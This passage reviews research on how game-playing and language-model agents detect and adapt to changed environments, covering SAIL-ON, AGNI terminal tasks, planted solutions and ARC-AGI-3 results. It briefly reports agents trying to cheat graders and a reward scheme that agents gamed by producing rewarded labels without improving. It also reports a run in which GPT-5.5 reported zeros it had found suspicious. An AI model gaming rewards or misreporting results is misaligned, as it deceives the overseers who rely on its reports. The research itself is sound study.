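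Coltrane is built to favour small changes because its designers expect most novelties to leave most of a game intact. It keeps a limited number of hypotheses. To detect when all of them are wrong, it tests whether the observations would be very improbable under every one. Bayes' rule alone cannot do this, because it only compares hypotheses already stated. When a player lands on an unexpected space, so many changes to the board could explain it that Coltrane sometimes has to keep thousands of hypotheses.

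To find out whether this machinery helped, Loyall and colleagues ran the same Monopoly agent with detection switched on and off. They chose 11 changes and played 100 games per change in each condition. The agent won 545 of the 1,100 games with detection on and 484 with it off. Most of the gain came from two changes:

| Change | Wins per 100 games, detection off | Wins per 100 games, detection on |
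|---|---|---|
| Red properties cost a quarter as much and charge ten times the rent | 43 | 64 |
| Boardwalk fills ten spaces | 39 | 61 |
| Average of the other nine changes | 45 | 47 |

These two changes create a new winning strategy, but an agent can use it only if it knows about the changes. By contrast, swapping Boardwalk and Park Place hardly changes how anyone should play.

Loyall and colleagues restricted Coltrane to events that occurred during play, so it could not inspect the board. It identified most changes to prices, colours and positions within two to four games. A change in the dice probabilities took 25 games, and a switch to a single die took 100, although Loyall and colleagues describe changes in the number of dice as quick to detect. Coltrane never detected an increase in the repair costs on certain cards.

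Independent evaluators then ran about 120 Monopoly trials with novelties that the designers did not know about. Coltrane won 50% of games before the change and 52% after it, against three opponents already programmed for the new rules. This is stronger evidence than a win rate against opponents that the change has disabled. Coltrane did worse at making pogo sticks, completing only 34% of the tasks after a change. The 2025 paper, which describes a later version, reports that Coltrane recovered to its earlier performance or better in an external evaluation.

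### Does detecting a novelty help?

SAIL-ON scored detection and reaction separately, and the two scores often diverged. An early example is the 2021 Monopoly agent described in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. The agent scores the position that each available move would produce. The score adds the value of its property, the rent it can expect to gain or lose in the short and long term, and the potential income from its most promising colour group. The agent halves a group's potential income for each property it still lacks, so two missing properties reduce it to a quarter.

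In the official evaluation, the best competing team's agent won 64% of unchanged games, against this agent's 76%. Their results with novelties were:

| Novelty | Detected | Games won | Best competitor: detected | Best competitor: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% | 20% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 65% | 20% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 24% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 80% | 62% |
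| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 90% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 20% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 3% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 13% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 20% | 68% |

The agent detected 75 to 90% of attribute novelties but only 40 to 48% of class novelties. Its win rate followed a different pattern. It missed two-thirds of the hard representation novelties and still won 82% of those games, whereas it detected nearly half of the hard class novelties and won only 29%. The correlation between detection and winning is about 0.2, too weak to mean much with only nine rows.

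A likely explanation is that the scoring formula takes many of its inputs from the current state of the game. If two properties swap places, the agent can use their new positions in its next calculation even if it never reports a novelty. The formula may have no term for a new kind of property or action, so the agent could detect one and still be unable to value it. The evaluators kept the novelties secret, so nobody outside the evaluation can check this explanation.

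Goel and colleagues tested several versions of one agent on the same novelties, which allows a more direct comparison. The agent's two optional parts are the reinforcement learner and a neural network that learns how the other players normally behave and flags unlikely actions.

| Version of the agent | Novelty correctly detected | False alarm before the change | Tasks completed after the change |
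|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and rules only | 83.3% | 3.2% | 64.4% |
| With behaviour model | 86.1% | 6.1% | 64.0% |
| With reinforcement learner | 84.7% | 2.3% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 61.9% |

The version that was best at detection completed the fewest tasks. Goel and colleagues think its two additions interfered with each other. When the learner experimented, the other players responded, the behaviour model flagged their responses as novel, and the agent spent even more time investigating. The team ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

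The behaviour model raised the detection of changes in other players' goals from 70% to 96%, but the share of tasks completed in those games rose only from 81% to 83%. In one of those games, a rival began to mine diamonds first, which could have left none for the agent. The basic version did well without detecting the change because its planner happened to mine diamonds early.

Detecting a novelty can even hurt an agent's performance. In one of Loyall and colleagues' own tests, the walls around the pogo-stick arena changed material, which was irrelevant to the task. Coltrane detected the change every time and then scored zero. The designers suspect that its planner ran out of time because it had so many new objects to consider.

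Holder and colleagues drew similar lessons from SAIL-ON as a whole. Good reactions did not depend directly on accurate detection, characterisation added little to adaptation, and some agents were resilient without adapting at all. The finding about characterisation may be narrow, because the programme asked agents to name the type of novelty. The label "attribute novelty" gives an agent much less to plan with than the knowledge that the cart weighs ten times as much. HYDRA's repairs and Coltrane's gains on the red properties both depended on specific knowledge of this kind.

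### Which novelties were hardest?

Langley expected agents to recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. The Monopoly results don't test this well, because the evaluation covered only class, attribute and representation novelties. But the agent detected attribute novelties much more easily than class novelties, which shows that changes he grouped together can differ greatly.

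Goel and colleagues' evaluation covered ten categories. These are the results for the version with only facts and rules:

| What changed | Novelty correctly detected | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of known players | 61% | 94% |
| Objects | 96% | 83% |
| Goals of other players | 70% | 81% |
| Representations | 85% | 67% |
| Interactions | 64% | 65% |
| Attributes | 87% | 59% |
| New players | 92% | 53% |
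| Events | 77% | 49% |
| Relations | 96% | 48% |
| Environment | 92% | 41% |

Objects were fairly easy, as Langley predicted, but the agent completed fewer tasks after changes to attributes than after changes to interactions. It also tended to do worse after changes that were easier to detect (the correlation between the two columns is about −0.5), perhaps because a change that disrupts the task also tends to reveal itself. For example, a thief who steals the agent's materials is easy to detect, while a rival who starts to behave differently may never affect the agent.

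The table isn't a fair test of the hypothesis either, because nobody matched the categories for severity. The attribute novelties included trees that gave no rubber, and a milder set would presumably have produced a higher score.

The rubber tap resembles the moved slingshot in *NovPhy*, which no AI agent could handle but people managed with little difficulty. Both changes had a simple solution that the agents' designers had not allowed them to try.

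### From small games to less tidy worlds

These agents received most of their information in a convenient form. In the pogo-stick game, the software listed the objects and players in the room by type. Goel and colleagues also tested a version that relied on images alone to detect novelty. It detected 57% of the changes, and in 34% of tournaments it raised a false alarm before anything had changed. It also got no description of what was new from the images, so it had little to guide its response.

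Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem over a long period. In tournaments without novelty, the behaviour model raised false alarms in 3 of 150 episodes. At that 2% rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 episodes is 64%. If each alarm sets off a repair or an investigation, an agent in service for months would waste a lot of effort and might damage a correct model.

Mohan and colleagues also assumed in their tests of HYDRA that only one thing changes, that it changes between episodes and that the change lasts. They defend the first assumption by analogy with machine faults, since two independent faults are much less likely than one. But novelties in the world often have a common cause. When Langley's underwater vehicle enters a new region, it meets kelp, currents and murky water together. A search that can alter only one quantity could not then find a correct repair,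 and the full search would have to consider far more combinations.

Games also let an agent fail and try again. HYDRA's quickest recovery from the heavier cart took six episodes, which is impressive in CartPole++ but would be far too many if each failure destroyed a vehicle. Destroying every birch solved the rubber problem because the game restarted with new trees. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that without such restarts, their learner could make its goal unreachable while exploring.

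Another obstacle is that the agent needs a good model to begin with. Experts wrote HYDRA's physics and the list of quantities it could alter, which is practical for a cart and a pole but much harder for a stretch of sea. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) may reduce this work. It uses language models to write world models as source code from a few observations, and extends the approach beyond the text-based and grid worlds of earlier studies. Such a model should be easier to repair piece by piece than a single large neural network. But a model learned from a few observations will contain more mistakes, and when a prediction fails, the agent will have to work out whether the world has changed or the model was wrong from the start.

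## How do language-model agents cope when their assumptions fail?

Language-model agents often detect that something has gone wrong, but they less reliably find the cause and change their approach. Unlike HYDRA or Coltrane, they have no explicit model of the world to repair. Software runs the language model in a loop in which the model writes a command, the computer executes it, and the model reads the result. The agent's assumptions come mostly from its training and can be seen only in what it does.

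The most direct evidence comes from *When Successful Strategies Fail*, a September 2026 study by researchers at the University of Illinois and Microsoft. They changed the software environments of agents that work in a computer terminal and measured how many more tasks the agents failed.

### Breaking an assumption behind a success

The study divides a task into an instruction, an environment and a grader program that checks the outcome. An environmental novelty changes only the environment, for example by making /workspace read-only, and breaks an assumption that a successful attempt relied on. The task must remain solvable, and the agent may recover in any way that respects the original task.

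The experimenters compare an agent's success rate on three versions of each task: the base version, the novel version, and a disclosed version in which the instruction states what has changed but not what to do about it. They calculate

adaptation gap = base rate − novel rate

disclosure gain = disclosed rate − novel rate

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

If an agent solves 84% of base tasks, 54% of novel ones and 75% of disclosed ones, its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points and its recovery fraction is 0.7.

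### How AGNI builds a changed task

The changes come from AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), an automated pipeline in which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, fills every role. With the read-only directory as an example, it works like this:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, such as "/workspace is writable".
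3. It proposes changes that would break an assumption. A change may affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is permitted to do or how the environment responds. Making the directory read-only affects what it is permitted to do.
4. It edits the environment and writes an adapted solution, which might restore write access before doing the original work.
5. AGNI runs both solutions. The original must fail and the adapted one must pass. GPT-5.5 then makes eight fresh attempts without being told of the change, and at least one must pass.
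6. GPT-5.5 reads the fresh attempts. AGNI rejects the change if any success involved no adaptation, or if any attempt tried to cheat the grader.

The fifth step screens out changes that no strategy could overcome, which was perhaps true of the Monopoly rule that tied rent to jail. In AGNI, the original solution's failure shows that the change matters, and the adapted solution's success shows that an agent can do something about it. These two results roughly correspond to Dannenhauer and colleagues' tests of relevance and controllability.

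### Results for seven models

The experimenters built 345 pairs of base and novel tasks from three collections: 140 from Endless Terminals (the ET-eval set), 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). Each of seven models attempted every task five times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after the change.

| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
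|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
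| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

The average gaps are 30.7 points on ET-eval, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on TB-2. A gap in points can mislead, because a model that rarely succeeds can lose only a few points. On TB-2, Mistral-Large-3's gap of 14.3 points is two-thirds of its base rate, while GPT-5.5's gap of 9.1 points is only a tenth. As a share of the base rate, the average gap is 37% on ET-eval, 41% on TB-Lite and 29% on TB-2.

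The models' rankings also changed. On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini was slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes and more than 12 points behind both afterwards. The same reversal occurred on TB-2, so it is probably real. Grok-4.20 also overtook GPT-OSS-120B on ET-eval, but the evidence for this reversal is weaker because the two were about 6 points apart after the changes, and with 140 pairs each rate has a margin of error of up to about 8 points. Their order did not change on the other two sets.

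More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate on changed ET-eval tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and shrank its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

### From noticing to revising

Telling the agents what had changed recovered an average of 71.7% of the performance lost on ET-eval (59.2% to 82.1% across the models). Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task. The rest came from difficulty acting on the change even when the agents knew about it.

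Disclosure helped much more than characterisation did in SAIL-ON, probably because it gives the agent the exact fact, not just the type of novelty. An agent that knows which directory is read-only can plan around it from its first command.

The experimenters had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the ET-eval runs to see where agents failed when faced with undisclosed changes. An agent "recognises" a change when it treats the evidence as unexpected, "diagnoses" it when it identifies the changed condition well enough to guide a response, and "revises" its strategy when it gets past the obstacle with a different method.

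| Share of runs that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 almost always got past a change once it had recognised it, while Grok-4.20 did so about 59% of the time. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

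In one example, the nohup command, which agents normally use to keep a server running in the background, would not start the server. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another, it kept trying launch commands that used nohup and never got a working server.

The comparison has some limits. GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 in a non-reasoning mode, so their settings may explain part of the difference, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash adapted well with no reasoning effort set. GPT-5.5 also judged its own runs. The last row partly measures success, because only a successful change of method counts as a revision. An agent that tried three sensible alternatives and failed with all of them would not be counted.

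### Which of the changes are structural?

The study describes eight changes in detail. These five show the range:

| Change | Assumption that fails | Closest earlier category |
|---|---|---|
| Log files use UTF-16 text encoding instead of UTF-8 | A plain text search will find the word ERROR | Representation novelty |
| A script named nohup runs in place of the usual command and blocks the server | The command does its usual job | A changed capability |
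| A setting makes the archiving program tar add "raw/" to every filename | The archive stores names as given | A changed setting |
| A setting stops the installer pip from searching for packages | A repaired pip can install packages | A changed setting |
| A data file repeats its header line before the third record | Only the first line is a header | An irregularity in the input |

None of these five changes introduces a new kind of thing. Whether they alter the dynamics depends on how the environment is described. If the description treats every command as an action with fixed effects, the dynamics have changed, because tar now behaves differently. If it includes the settings that tar reads, tar's rules are the same and only the starting situation has changed. All five qualify as novelties under the study's own definition, because a strategy that used to work now fails.

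The practical test from the third section is whether the agent has to change its model or only re-estimate something already in it. A language model trained on software manuals has probably read about text encodings and tar's options, so it doesn't need to learn that such settings can exist. It only needs to find out which of many familiar possibilities is the problem. AGNI therefore mainly tests diagnosis among known possibilities, which can still be hard. In one run with the re-encoded logs, GPT-5.5 noticed that its counts of zero were suspicious, repeated the same kind of search and then reported zeros.

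These changes are also fairly realistic. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, rated 72% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility.

### What the selection of tasks does to the scores

The filters affect the scores in opposite directions. AGNI keeps a change only if GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight attempts. A change that GPT-5.5 solves 5% of the time has a 34% chance of passing, while one that it solves half the time is almost certain to pass. This filter therefore tends to remove the hardest changes, which makes the agents look better at adapting than they would if every solvable change were kept.

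However, the original solution must fail, and the generator is instructed to make changes that lower the success rate of weaker or less careful agents. A random update to a computer would usually break much less. Because the design builds in some drop in performance, the 30.7 points should not be read as an estimate of how often environmental changes defeat agents in ordinary use. The differences between models and the stages at which they failed are more informative.

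Although the changes target GPT-5.5's strategies, other models usually encountered them too. Between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs on changed tasks touched the changed component, and at most 2.7% of a model's successes avoided it.

### Training on changed environments

The experimenters also trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, has the model attempt a task many times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest. ECHO also trains the model to predict the terminal's output. These are the 8B model's results on ET-eval:

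| Training | Base | Novel | Gap in points | Novel as a share of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO on 8,000 ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO on 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO on 4,000 tasks in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
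| The same, with the agent stating the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary training raised both the base and novel success rates but widened the gap between them. It is less clear that this training made the model worse at adapting, because the novel rate was the same share of the base rate after GRPO as before, and that share nearly doubled after ECHO. ECHO may have done better because learning to predict the terminal's output also helps an agent notice unexpected output, but the study does not test this explanation.

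Training on changed environments had a clearer effect. With the same amount of data, it more than doubled GRPO's novel rate without lowering the base rate much. In the last row, the agent also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, which helped further.

Rewarding those labels directly worked less well. One scheme rewarded the agent for trying new fixes after a failure that it had labelled as diagnosed or revised. The share of failures followed by such a label rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. However, the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and the novel rate fell to 25.1%. The agent learned to show the rewarded behaviour without getting better at the task.

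These gains may not generalize far. The trained models had not seen the test changes, but the same pipeline produced both the training and test changes, so this is still a held-out test, with changes as the held-out samples. Lehman and colleagues' objection to meta-learning also applies, because the agent may have practised the kinds of change that AGNI tends to make. On TB-Lite, whose tasks came from a different source, training on paired versions raised the 8B model's novel rate only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

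### Agents that ignore what they find

An agent can also miss a change that would help it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In two sets of programming and terminal tasks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks with simulated apps, it was a command whose documentation said it returned the complete solution.

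| Task set | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened, ran or called the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. On AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B encountered the documentation in 97.54% of runs but called the command in 0.53%.

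In most cases, the agents' reasoning never mentioned the solution. A language model that classified the reasoning found no case of an agent suspecting a trap. The agents could understand the solution, since they used it when the researchers put it in the instruction.

Engländer and colleagues found that more reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B more likely to use a solution it had seen when working on Terminal-Bench tasks. Among runs in which the model saw the solution, it used the solution in 18% at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. Giving agents a dedicated editing tool raised their success rate on SWE-Bench Verified but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen.

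The old strategy still works when an answer is planted, as it does with the unlocked door in NovGrid, so nothing forces the agent to reconsider. In the AGNI tasks, the old strategy fails, which gives the agent a reason to look for a cause. Planted answers are also unusual in real work, and ignoring one is a much less serious fault than repeating a command that has just failed.

Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of extra fine-tuning to make agents use what they found, including one that removed files partway through a task and later restored them, but none worked. The AGNI training may have done better because it rewarded success on tasks where the old approach was no longer enough.

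*When Successful Strategies Fail* lists other 2026 studies that alter which tools an agent has, how it must call them or what errors occur at runtime. Most of these studies use predefined kinds of change, while AGNI derives its changes from what a successful agent did.

### Games with undisclosed rules

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to a test of unfamiliar rules. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours and at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels add new objects, concepts or constraints (*VISTA*, 2026).

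The designers avoid letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and they require every game to differ from existing ones. They check this by comparing the programs that solve the games. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than their two separate solutions combined.

ARC-AGI-3 scores agents on efficiency. When the test was released in March 2026, the score for each completed level was the human number of actions divided by the agent's number, with the result squared, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. An agent that took 20 actions where the human baseline was 10 would get 25% for that level.

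Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run that kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the record grew too long. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such general-purpose settings as fair but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning.

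| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of four frontier models | 0.37% | The Decoder |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | 7.8% | The Decoder |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's settings | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
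| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | ARC Prize |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | ARC Prize |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | ARC Prize |

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 also used a provider adapter for its perfect score. Smaller models scored far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% on 7 October and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% on 17 October.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores show how much adaptation depends on memory, since an agent that loses its reasoning between moves has to work out the rules again from its notes. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote the games' mechanics down as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper from November 2026, argues that current language-model agents explore by varying how they sample from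 a fixed distribution, without updating a predictive model of their surroundings. Astra's play is hard to reconcile with this claim, because its written rules seem to have served as such a model.

Better handling of the unfamiliar may not explain the whole rise, because part of the original difficulty may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text, though only approximately, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five.

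Developers have also known the format since March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This was only one private test, and several models have since overtaken Opus 5, so the result is weak evidence about the models of November.

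ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out part of the problem of novelty. Its players know from the start that they don't know the rules, so they have no successful strategy to abandon. AGNI's agents, by contrast, begin with a plan that would have worked before the task changed. GPT-5.5 solved 74.5% of the changed tasks in ET-eval, but Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that it scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. The two scales are not comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that finding a fault in familiar software and learning the rules of an unfamiliar game are separate abilities. The AGNI study included none of the models that have since come close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so its results do not show how well those models revise a plan that has stopped working.
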